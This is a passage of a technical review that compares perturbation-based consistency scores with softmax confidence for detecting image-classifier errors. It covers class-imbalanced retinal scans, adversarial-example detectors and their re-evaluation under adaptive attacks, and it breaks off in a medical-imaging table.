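They computed two scores from the copies. Label stability is the share of copies that keep the original label, and confidence deviation is the average absolute change in the top probability. The consistency score $C$ gives equal weight to label stability $S$ and to one minus the deviation $D$:

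$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

In the cat example from the first section, two of the four copies kept the label, so $S$ is 0.5. The top probabilities of the copies differed from the original 0.70 by 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so $D$ is 0.1 and the consistency score is 0.70.

### Five families of networks

In each evaluation, Kalita and Singh drew 1,000 test images and measured how well each score separated right from wrong predictions. They repeated every setting with three random seeds.

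The largest family, with 48 evaluations, uses four convolutional networks on each of the four image collections. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and Kalita and Singh froze their weights and trained only a new final layer. Another 36 evaluations use three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, prepared in the same way. Fourteen networks that other people had trained on CIFAR-10 from start to finish account for 42 evaluations, and a mixed set of 13 frozen networks on CIFAR-10 accounts for 39. The last 36 use small ensembles, each of which averages five final layers on top of one frozen network.

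The 201 evaluations are not all independent, because seven of the 13 networks in the mixed set also belong to the first two families and the ensembles reuse the frozen convolutional networks.

### What a change of label requires

A label can flip only if the logits move far enough to close the gap between the top two classes. Let $z$ be the logits of the original image, $z'$ those of a copy, and $\Delta = z' - z$ the logit displacement. Let $\gamma$ be the logit margin of the original and $\hat y$ its predicted class.

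Suppose the copy's label changes to class $j$. On the original, class $j$ was at least $\gamma$ behind $\hat y$. On the copy it has caught up, so the gap has closed by at least $\gamma$:

$$\gamma \leq \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat y} \leq |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat y}|$$

For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, $(a+b)^2 \leq 2(a^2+b^2)$, because the difference between the two sides is $(a-b)^2$. Applying this to $|\Delta_j|$ and $|\Delta_{\hat y}|$, and noting that the other classes can only add to the length of $\Delta$, gives

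$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

A flip therefore requires the margin to be at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the displacement. Take an image with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox, so that its margin is 2, and three possible copies:

| Logits of the copy | Displacement | $\sqrt{2}$ × its length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 2.4, 1.3 | −0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.0 | a flip is impossible |
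| 3, 3, 1 | −1, 1, 0 | 2.0 | cat and dog tie |
| 6, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 4.9 | a flip is allowed but does not happen |

The second copy reaches the limit exactly, so no constant smaller than $\sqrt{2}$ would work. In the third, all the logits rise by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. A large displacement is necessary for a flip but does not guarantee one.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, had already proved the version of this rule that uses a Lipschitz constant. For a network with ordinary training, the constant they could compute was about 40 times larger than their estimate of the true one, so the guaranteed distance was about 40 times too short. Kalita and Singh avoid the constant by measuring the displacement directly, but they have to run the network on the copy.

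A similar rule holds when the input stays the same. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) studies text classifiers whose label for a text can vary with numerical precision or with how the computer executes the calculation. If no logit moves by more than $\epsilon$, the label can change only when the margin is at most $2\epsilon$. In the experiments, label changes were concentrated among texts with small margins.

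### When copies can add information

Under the inequality, a flip depends on the margin and the displacement. Softmax confidence already reflects the margin, so the perturbed copies can add new information only through the displacement.

Kalita and Singh turn this into an exact condition. Label stability and confidence deviation depend only on the original logits and the displacements. If, among images with the same original logits, the displacements are distributed the same way for right and wrong predictions, the two scores add no information about correctness beyond the logits. No combination of the scores and the logits can then rank errors better than the best score computed from the logits alone.

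For example, 100 predictions with identical logits might include 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones. If the perturbations flip 10% of each group, eight right and two wrong predictions flip, so the flipped group has an error rate of 20%, the same as all 100. If the perturbations instead flip 5% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, the flipped group has four right and ten wrong. Its error rate is 71%, while the error rate of the stable group falls to 12%.

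The condition compares the copies with the best possible score from the original logits, which may not be softmax confidence. If softmax confidence makes poor use of the logits, a score built from the copies could therefore beat it even where the condition holds.

### Clean images

Softmax confidence beat the consistency score on all four image collections. These are the AUROCs for the frozen convolutional networks:

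| Image collection | Softmax confidence | Logit margin | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.802 | 0.737 |
| STL-10 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.766 |
| Intel scenes | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.683 |
| OCTMNIST | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.693 | 0.616 |
| All four | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |

The consistency score did worse than softmax confidence in all 16 combinations of network and collection, by an average of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Averaged over all coverage levels, the error rate on the answered images was 5.5% for softmax confidence and 7.1% for the consistency score. The rounding problem that weakened softmax confidence in some earlier studies can't have mattered much here, since the logit margin skips the softmax and did about as well as softmax confidence.

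Label stability does badly partly because, with six copies, it can take only seven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/6. On STL-10, one of the networks had an average label stability of 0.974, so at least 84% of the images had no flips. The score cannot rank those images against one another.

The other families gave the same order:

| Family | Softmax confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
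|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Mixed set of 13 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score came closest to confidence on the networks trained on CIFAR-10, where it beat confidence in 3 of 42 runs. With the transformers it beat confidence in 6 of 36 runs, all on STL-10, where it did worse than the logit margin. It never beat confidence in the last two families.

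Using the copies also made the measured computation 8 to 15 times slower, depending on the network, because each image needed seven runs instead of one.

Because the confidence deviation can miss a change of label, Kalita and Singh tried replacing it with either the change in the original class's probability or a distance between the full lists of probabilities. These gave AUROCs of 0.817 and 0.828 respectively, compared with 0.819 for the original deviation and 0.876 for confidence. Rescaling the deviation to run from 0 to 1 gave 0.833. Changing the weight on label stability made almost no difference.

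### Confident errors and displacement at a fixed margin

Kalita and Singh tested whether the copies caught the errors that confidence misses, which would make a low overall AUROC matter less. They looked at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, about 600 per run, of which about 15 were wrong. On this group, label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.692 for the consistency score and 0.773 for the logit margin. Adding label stability to a model that already used the confidence and the margin raised its AUROC by 0.001.

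They also tested the redundancy condition directly on the 84 runs with frozen convolutional networks and transformers. In each run they sorted the images into ten groups by logit margin and checked whether, within each group, wrong predictions had larger displacements than right ones. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5 in 37 of the 84 runs, about what chance would give. Mild changes move the logits of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, so the margin largely decides which labels flip.

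The test used only groups with at least five right and five wrong predictions, so it often left out the groups with the largest margins, which contain the most confident errors. A network that is 95% accurate, for example, makes only about 50 errors on 1,000 images, most of them at small margins. The test also measured the size of the displacement but not its direction, so it could not distinguish a move towards a rival class from an equally large move away from it. Label stability partly captures the direction, but it did only slightly better within the groups, at 0.535.

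### Averaging the copies

On the networks trained on CIFAR-10, one score based on copies of the image beat softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.939 compared with 0.920. This score averages the confidence over mirrored copies and copies shifted by two pixels. On the mixed set of 13 networks, it tied with softmax confidence at 0.865.

On the mixed set, the share of mirrored and shifted copies that agreed on the label had an AUROC of only 0.742, much worse than averaging the outputs on the same kind of copies. Bahat and Shakhnarovich did not compare the two methods, but this result makes it more likely that their trained detector gained from the copies by averaging.

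Kalita and Singh had predicted in writing that no score of this type would beat softmax confidence on clean images, and they report the averaged confidence as the exception. They say this is because it better estimates the probability that the clean prediction is right. However, an average over copies is also a function of the original logits and the displacements, so the redundancy condition applies to it too. Either softmax confidence uses the original logits poorly, or right and wrong predictions do respond differently to mirroring and shifting. The measurement of 0.515 can't rule out the second explanation, because it used the six other changes and different networks.

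### Noisy images

The redundancy condition should fail when something has corrupted the original logits. Kalita and Singh tested this with the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. Over all corruptions together, the consistency score still did slightly worse than confidence, with an AUROC of 0.828 compared with 0.835.

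The results depended on the type of corruption. The consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise, but it was about 0.04 worse on blurred images and no better on weather effects and digital distortions.

The networks were also most overconfident on noisy images, where their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. Kalita and Singh fitted one model to the confidence scores alone and another to the confidence and consistency scores together, then compared the two on each of the 19 corruptions. Adding consistency helped more on corruptions where the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88), and the gain averaged 0.13 for noise.

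Blurring was the most useful single change on noisy images. A score from the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label then changes, the noise probably produced the original label. Two noisy images can have the same logits, one because the network recognised the object and the other because of the noise, but only the second image's label is likely to change when the noise is reduced.

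Shin and Kim found a related pattern with their feature-based score on ImageNet networks. In both studies, an extra signal helped more where confidence ranked errors less well. Shin and Kim compared two versions of one network that differed only in the last stage of training. On clean images, confidence ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.878 in one version and 0.865 in the other. Averaged over changed images, their score raised the AUROC by 0.0008 in the first version and 0.0042 in the second.

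### Transfer to other kinds of corruption

The gain of 0.13 came from models fitted on labelled images with the same corruption as the test images. A system in use rarely has such labels. With other training images, most of the gain on noise disappeared:

| Images used to fit the combined model | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other noise | 0.067 |
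| All other corruptions, without any noise | 0.002 |
| Clean images only | 0.009 |

A model fitted on the other families did worse with the consistency scores than without them, by 0.046 for blur and 0.012 for digital distortions.

The plain consistency score needs no fitting or labels, and it beat the margin at detecting errors on noisy images. On blurred images it does worse than the margin, so someone has to know that the images are noisy before switching to it. That could be possible in a factory whose camera is known to be noisy in dim light, but not for a service that accepts photographs from anyone.

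Stronger changes did not help either. On clean CIFAR-10 images, raising the strength of all six changes through five levels lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755, while the AUROC of softmax confidence stayed at 0.920.

Kalita and Singh also asked whether a whole network's consistency on clean images predicts how well it will perform on corrupted ones. Over the 13 mixed networks, clean accuracy predicted the ranking on corrupted images almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99, and consistency added nothing. Consistency had a correlation of 0.79 with how much better a network did than its clean accuracy suggested, but removing one badly undertrained network reduced that correlation to 0.19.

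The results were mixed on images from unfamiliar datasets. The consistency score separated CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.890 for confidence. A version that used only the noisy copy reached 0.910. Both versions were slightly worse than confidence at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than SVHN's do.

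### A guarantee against flips

The inequality can also serve to promise that a label will survive the six changes without running them on the new image. The displacement of the new image is then unknown, so Kalita and Singh take a limit from other images:

1. Collect $n$ images from the source that the system will face. They need no labels.
2. Run the six copies of each image and record $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest displacement.
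3. Choose a risk level $\beta$, sort the recorded values and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 5\%$, this is the 951st smallest.
4. Certify a new image if its logit margin is larger than this value.

If a certified image's label flips anyway, the inequality implies that the image's largest displacement, times $\sqrt{2}$, is above the chosen value. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, so the probability that it exceeds the 951st is at most 5%. None of these steps uses the correct answers, because the guarantee concerns only whether the label stays the same.

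Kalita and Singh tried the rule in the 84 frozen runs:

| Risk level $\beta$ | Images certified | Certified and flipped | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | below 0.01% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run violated the guarantee. In the worst run at the 5% level, 0.3% of images were both certified and flipped. Flips are much rarer than the guarantee allows because a displacement above the limit flips a label with a large margin only if it also points in almost exactly the wrong direction.

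The 5% guarantee limits the share of all images that are certified and then flip, so more than 5% of the certified images can flip. With 23.2% of images certified, up to about 22% of those could flip without breaking the guarantee. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the rule certified only 1.2% of images at the 5% level, so the guarantee would have held even if every certified label had flipped. For transformers on STL-10, the rule certified 63.5%.

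The guarantee also does not cover the accuracy of the certified images. Their accuracy is high because the rule is a threshold on the logit margin, and predictions with large margins tend to be right. A guarantee about errors requires labels. Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to choose a threshold on the entropy of a CIFAR-10 network, so that the error rate among accepted predictions would be at most 5%, with 95% confidence. That threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

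The guarantee no longer applies if the images change. With a limit set on clean CIFAR-10 images, the rule certified only 0.02% to 0.8% of corrupted images. None of the certified images flipped, but the rule certified too few to be of much use.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a related method that aims to cover every possible change of a given size, not just the six changes. It also calibrates on unlabelled images and allows a small average rate of false approvals, but it builds on the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, in which noisy copies vote on the label. On ImageNet, for changes of size up to 0.14, its certificate needed one run of the network and covered 56% of images, while standard smoothing needed 1,950 runs and covered 70%. Choosing the label by vote took another 50 runs with either method, so the saving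 was smaller in practice.

### Stable errors on retinal scans

On OCTMNIST the networks were often wrong, but their predictions seldom changed when the scans were perturbed. The frozen ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 62.9% and a label stability of 0.913. Even if all the label changes had occurred on misclassified scans, about three quarters of the perturbed copies of those scans would have received the same wrong label.

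Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MedMNIST v2*, made OCTMNIST by cropping 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina and shrinking them to 28 × 28 pixels. Each scan shows abnormal blood vessels, swelling caused by diabetes, fatty deposits called drusen, or a normal retina. They kept the original collection's separate set of 1,000 scans for testing and split the rest into 97,477 for training and 10,832 for validation.

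OCTMNIST's classes are balanced in the test set but not in the training set. According to *Multi-Scale-Denoising Residual Convolutional Network for Retinal Disease Classification Using OCT*, the 1,000 test scans include 250 of each class. In the training set, 47.2% of the scans are normal and 8.0% show drusen. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised 12% of the drusen scans in the test set, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

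Kalita and Singh summarise this by subtracting a network's average consistency score from its accuracy. Since the consistency score is nearly always above 0.9, the difference is negative whenever the network makes more than a few errors. It was negative in all 28 combinations of frozen network and image collection. On OCTMNIST it was about −0.3, much further below zero than on the other collections.

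One suspect was the networks' training on ImageNet photographs, which look nothing like retinal scans. Kalita and Singh therefore trained a ResNet-18 in several ways:

| Training | Accuracy | Label stability | Gap, test scans | Gap, validation scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New final layer, 5 passes through the data | 62.9% | 0.913 | −0.301 | −0.128 |
| New final layer, up to 30 passes | 62.2% | 0.917 | −0.310 | −0.124 |
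| All layers retrained | 74.2% | 0.877 | −0.156 | −0.021 |
| Trained only on retinal scans | 75.3% | 0.953 | −0.206 | −0.078 |

Training without any photographs did not remove the gap. At the point in training when this network was as accurate as the frozen one, its gap was slightly larger (−0.331 compared with −0.308). The last column points to the class shares as the cause, because the gap is much smaller on the validation scans, which have the same class mix as the training scans.

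### Correcting the class shares

If the class shares are the cause, correcting for them should shrink the gap. The correction adds to each logit the logarithm of the ratio of the class's share in the test set to its share in the training set. This is $\ln(0.25/0.080)$, or 1.14, for drusen and $\ln(0.25/0.472)$, or −0.64, for a normal retina. The correction changes a prediction from normal to drusen if the drusen logit was less than 1.78 below the normal logit and no other class has a higher corrected logit.

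Over 33 runs with convolutional networks, the correction reduced the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. When Kalita and Singh estimated the test shares from the network's own predictions instead of using the true shares, the gap shrank only to −0.224. They do not explain the remaining gap.

They then produced the same failure on CIFAR-10 by cutting the training images of birds and cats, as described in the two-class example, and testing on equal numbers of every class:

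| Bird and cat images kept | Accuracy | Birds and cats recognised | Their label stability | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.3% | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 82.1% | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 74.9% | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

This is stronger evidence than the retinal scans give, because only the number of training images changed between the rows. Label stability on images from the rare classes was about the same whether the network recognised 48% of them or 9%. The correction removed most of the extra gap without perturbing any images. A hospital worried about such errors would learn more by comparing its mix of patients with the training data and checking how many cases of each disease the network finds than by perturbing its scans.

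The consistency score can also fail in the opposite way, by being high for a network with low confidence. Kalita and Singh trained a final layer for only 50 steps, and it classified 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with an average confidence of 0.255. Its probabilities hardly moved under the six changes, so its consistency score was 0.945, close to the 0.955 of a fully trained layer.

### Small images and mild changes

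Most of the images in the study are 28 to 150 pixels wide. The study uses ImageNet only as a source of frozen weights, so the results do not directly cover large photographs or networks trained on them. The broad pattern matches Shin and Kim's finding at ImageNet scale that most feature-based scores give the same information as confidence, although those scores do not use altered copies of the image.

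The six changes are deliberately mild, and the stronger versions did worse on CIFAR-10. But six hand-picked changes are a small sample of the possible ones, and the ranking of networks by consistency depended on which of the six Kalita and Singh used. When they used just one, the rank correlation with the ranking from all six averaged only 0.44.

The study did not test ensembles of separately trained networks, which would be more varied than its own ensembles, whose members share one frozen network and differ only in the final layer. It also did not train a detector on all the copies' logits. Kalita and Singh combined the copies through a few summary scores, whereas Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained such a detector and gained 0.033 on STL-10, with a much weaker classifier.

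## Adversarial images: stability when confidence is misled on purpose

Noise in a photograph can accidentally raise a network's confidence in a wrong label, and an attacker can raise it deliberately. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, to make the network misclassify it. Many attacks keep raising the wrong class's logit after the label changes, as far as a set limit on the pixel changes allows. The softmax confidence then mostly reflects how well the attack worked, and it can be higher than for a genuine photograph.

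Stability might still signal a wrong prediction when an attack misleads confidence, because the attacker fits the changes to one exact image. Blurring the image or adding noise disturbs those changes but hardly affects the animal in the picture. If the attack pushed the image only just over a decision boundary, a mild disturbance could push it back. In that case the redundancy condition fails, because two images with the same logits, one genuine and one attacked, respond differently to the same blur.

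### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a detector on this idea. They ran the network on the original image and on copies with less detail, including one with fewer colour levels, one with each pixel replaced by the median of a small window, and one smoothed by averaging similar patches. For each copy, they added up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's, which gives a number from 0 to 2. They then kept the largest of these sums.

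Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat gets 0.95 for dog and 0.05 for cat, and smoothing changes these to 0.25 and 0.75. The score is the sum of the two changes, 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector rejects the image. If the dog probability had fallen only to 0.45, the label would still have flipped, but the score would have been 1.0, too low for the detector to reject the image. The threshold is high because Xu and colleagues set it so that about 5% of genuine images would exceed it, and squeezing also changes the output for many genuine colour photographs. For handwritten digits the threshold was only 0.0029, because reducing a digit to pure black and white hardly alters it. This reduction can also remove an attacker's changes, since a dark pixel raised from 0.1 to 0.4 still rounds to 0.

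Xu and colleagues tested the detector on up to eleven attack methods that ignored it:

| Image collection | Successful attacks detected | Genuine images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from some refined attacks that make very small changes, but only 21% of those from a simple one-step attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing works best against small changes. If attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber detections. With 10 attacks among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the detector would catch about 8 and reject nearly 500 genuine images.

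An attacker who knew about the detector was tested only on images of digits. That attacker succeeded on 68% of images when the changes could be of any size, but on 1% when no pixel could change by more than 30% of the full range. Digits are an easy case for the defender, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

### How the logits move under noise

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) used random noise instead of smoothing. They found that noise usually raises the probability of an attacked image's original class, but not enough to restore the label. A flip rate would not show this increase, so they measured it in the logits.

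An attacked photograph of a cat might have logits of 7 for dog and 3 for cat. Over many noisy copies, the logits might average 5.5 and 4.5, so the gap shrinks by 3. For a genuine photograph of a dog with the same two logits, the averages might be 6.5 and 3, so the gap shrinks by only 0.5. The label is "dog" throughout, but the gap shrinks six times as much for the attacked image. The gap normally changes more for some pairs of classes than for others, so Roth and colleagues compared each change with what is usual for that pair, and rejected an image if its gap to any class shrank by more than the pair's threshold.

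With the best network on CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of attacked images and rejected 0.2% of genuine ones. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6% of attacked images and rejected at most 1.9% of genuine ones.

Roth and colleagues also found that attacked images do not lie unusually close to a decision boundary. The average distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for genuine ones. However, an attacked image was about 13 times closer to its own original than to any other image in the collection, and random steps away from it tended to raise the probability of the original class. "Just over the boundary" is therefore a loose description of attacked images, since they are no closer to the boundary than genuine images but have many more directions around them that lead back towards one particular class.

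Roth and colleagues then attacked their own detector with image changes chosen to work on average over 100 noisy copies. Detection fell to between 71% and 81% on three CIFAR-10 networks, which was still far better than earlier detectors had managed against an informed attacker.

### When too much stability is suspicious

An attacker who expects a noise test can push the image deeper into the wrong class, where noise no longer disturbs it. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector meant to catch these images too. Genuine photographs usually withstand random noise, but a search along the gradient can flip their label with a tiny change, as Sutton and colleagues also found. An image deep inside a class is harder to flip this way. The detector therefore rejects an image if noise changes its probabilities a lot, or if a gradient search needs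 many steps to change its label. It treats a long distance to the boundary as evidence of an attack, whereas an error score would treat it as a sign that the prediction is correct.

Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against an attacker who knew its full design. In the worst case, it caught 49% of attacked images while rejecting 20% of genuine ones, and 26% while rejecting 10%. Rejecting images at random would catch 20% and 10%, respectively. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% under the same kind of informed attack, even while rejecting 20% of genuine images. These attacks could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range, which often left visible marks.

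The detector was also slow, taking about five seconds per genuine photograph. On CIFAR-10 it caught 37% of adversarial images in the worst case, at a 20% false alarm rate. Yu and colleagues advise against using it there because noise easily disturbs networks trained on those small images. Their main argument was that passing one of the test's two parts makes it harder for an attacker to pass the other.

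### The 2020 re-evaluation

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, including these two detectors from 2019. Most of the original papers had already tested their defences against attackers who knew how they worked. Tramèr and colleagues designed a new attack for each defence and at least partly defeated all thirteen. The detection rate of Roth and colleagues' test fell from 71.4% to 0%. The detection rate of Yu and colleagues' detector also fell to 0%, while the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet.

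Their explanation is that the detectors had learned to recognise patterns typical of standard attacks. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops right at the boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. An attack that pushes the wrong class as high as it can produces abnormal confidence. An attacker doesn't have to do either. Tramèr and colleagues could alter pictures of other things until their outputs had the ordinary confidence and resistance to noise of a genuine photograph of a dog. They also found altered images that resisted noise and still lay near a boundary, a combination that Yu and colleagues had thought an attacker could hardly achieve.

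The idea behind the detector may still have some merit. Yu and colleagues' code took its gradient steps in a non-standard way, which made the number of steps a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have worked better, but they did not test it.

The divergence between an image and its mirrored copy, which Bahat and colleagues also used on ordinary errors, was not among the thirteen. In their test on ImageNet, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, an attacker who knew about the detector got past it every time. Computing the divergence at a temperature of 0.12 reduced the attacker's success rate to 53%. The attacker also had to change the images about ten times as much as one who ignored the detector, which made the changes visible to people. This makes the attack meaningfully harder, but the designers were testing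 their own method, as Roth and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had.

### Fourteen networks under attack

Kalita and Singh attacked the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 images in each of 42 runs. This attack did not take the scores into account. The size of an attack is the most that any pixel value may change, in steps of 1/255 of the full brightness range. The table gives the AUROC for telling clean images from attacked ones, which should score as less trustworthy.

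| Score | Size 2/255 | Size 4/255 | Size 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score, noisy copy only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance from training features | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score beat confidence in all 42 runs at every attack size, as Kalita and Singh had predicted in writing. The score became weaker as the attack grew, probably because a larger attack moves the image further into the wrong class. The best score was the movement of internal features, or how far the values in the network's second-to-last layer shift under the same six mild changes, but it requires access to the inside of the network.

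An AUROC near 0 means that the score separates the two groups almost perfectly, but with the ranking reversed. Treating high confidence as suspicious would therefore have given an AUROC of 0.90 at the middle size and 0.98 at the largest, better than the consistency score. However, this rule would be useless for ordinary errors, and an attacker could defeat it by stopping at a normal level of confidence.

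The noisy copy did badly on its own, although Roth and colleagues had built a strong detector from noise. Kalita and Singh used very mild noise and scored changes in the label and the top probability, whereas Roth and colleagues measured changes in the gaps between logits. A strongly attacked image can have a top probability so close to 1 that mild noise hardly changes it.

### An attacker who also wants stability

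On four of the 14 networks, Kalita and Singh then tested an attacker who knows about the consistency score. This attack tries to change the label while keeping the new output steady under the six mild changes. A weight sets how much stability counts, and at a weight of 0 the attack ignores it. The last two columns show how well each score separates right from wrong predictions among the attacked images.

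| Size | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | Attack detection, consistency | Error ranking, consistency | Error ranking, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

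At size 4/255, the highest weight on stability cut detection from 0.81 to 0.09, so the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones. But the attack then changed only 6% of the labels, down from 98%. The easiest way to make an image very stable is to leave it in its own class, and at this weight the attack mostly did that.

The middle weight is more worrying for a defender because, at a perturbation size of 8/255, it still changed 86% of the labels and detection was only 0.67. An attacker would choose it over a setting that is almost undetectable but changes very few labels.

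These figures come from one attack, so they are a lower limit on what attackers could achieve. Kalita and Singh tried three weights and 20 search steps, and say that a stronger or differently weighted attack might get around the trade-off. Something similar happened with Yu and colleagues' detector. They too combined several goals in one attack, found that the goals conflicted, and concluded that an attacker could hardly meet them all. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the combined objective was hard to optimise, and met all the goals with a simpler attack. The low success rate in the 2026 test could also be due to an objective that is hard to optimise.

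### Detecting an attack and ranking errors

In the same table, error ranking by the consistency score stays between 0.79 and 0.87 even where attack detection drops sharply. The two tasks differ because error ranking separates wrong predictions from right ones, whatever the cause, while attack detection separates altered images from unaltered ones, whether or not the prediction is right.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 images and changes the network's label for 6 of them. If all 100 are more stable than any clean image, detection fails completely. If the 6 mislabeled images are also the least stable of the 100, the score still ranks the errors perfectly within that group. Much of the detection failure at the highest weight is harmless to someone who only wants correct labels, because the network still labels most of the undetected images correctly. The failure does matter to an operator who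 wants to identify and block the attacker.

Ordinary errors are also harder to detect than attacks not designed to evade the detector. On ImageNet, Bahat and colleagues' mirrored-copy divergence detected such attacks with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.823 for ordinary errors under the same top-five rule.

At the informed attack's highest weight, few labels changed, so many of the errors behind the ranking figures may be ones the networks would have made anyway. The figures also compare attacked images only with one another. A deployed system would set its threshold on clean images, and the attacked images looked more stable than those, so even the least stable wrong predictions could pass. Kalita and Singh report the ranking for clean and attacked images mixed together only under the attack that ignored the detector. In that test, at size 2/255, the consistency score reached 0.87 and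 confidence 0.32.

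## Medical images: altered copies and the choice to refer a case

A clinic that does not trust a network with every scan can use it for the clear ones and send the doubtful ones to a doctor. Doctors have time for only so many scans, so the score used to choose them should rank the network's likely mistakes first. Perturbation spread cannot do this for stable errors, which persist when the image is altered, such as those on the retinal scans in the 201 evaluations.

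### Diabetic retinopathy

Doctors screen for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, with photographs of the back of the eye. In 2018 Murat Ayhan and Philipp Berens used altered copies of these photographs to measure a network's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a review of 22 studies by Kurz, Hauser and colleagues (2022), describes this method.

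Ayhan and Berens made 128 altered copies of each photograph by cropping, resizing and recolouring it, then ran the network on every copy. They measured spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the 128 outputs. If a quarter of the copies get a disease probability below 0.40 and a quarter get one above 0.70, the range is 0.30. A few extreme outputs do not affect it, which is useful if some crops cut away the only damaged spot.

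They then set aside the most uncertain photographs, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured the network's diagnostic AUROC on the rest, meaning how well it separated diseased from healthy eyes. The AUROC rose. This is weak evidence for altered copies in particular, because Kurz and colleagues report similar gains for dropout, ensembles and networks that output an uncertainty directly.

In 2020 Ayhan and colleagues compared the copies with temperature scaling and with an ensemble of three networks. The median probability over the 128 copies was the best calibrated. The copies and the ensemble were equally good at choosing which photographs to refer, and both generalized better than temperature scaling to another set of photographs. Experienced physicians also found the uncertain cases difficult. That suggests the spread reflects something in the image and not only in the network, but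 it also means that a doctor may get some of the referred cases wrong, which referral curves don't account for.

### When altered copies harm the diagnosis

Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested altered copies on three collections from MedMNIST, the family of 28-pixel medical images that also includes the retinal scans. They show colorectal tissue (PathMNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). The four models ranged from a logistic regression with about 21,000 parameters to a ResNet-18 with 11 million. Medeiros flipped each image, rotated it by up to 15 degrees, cropped up to a fifth of it, changed its brightness and contrast by up to 30%, and blurred it. He then averaged the outputs on 50 such copies, leaving out the original. For the two convolutional networks, the accuracies were:

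| Images | Network | Original image | 50 altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | Small network | 88.1% | 59.6% |
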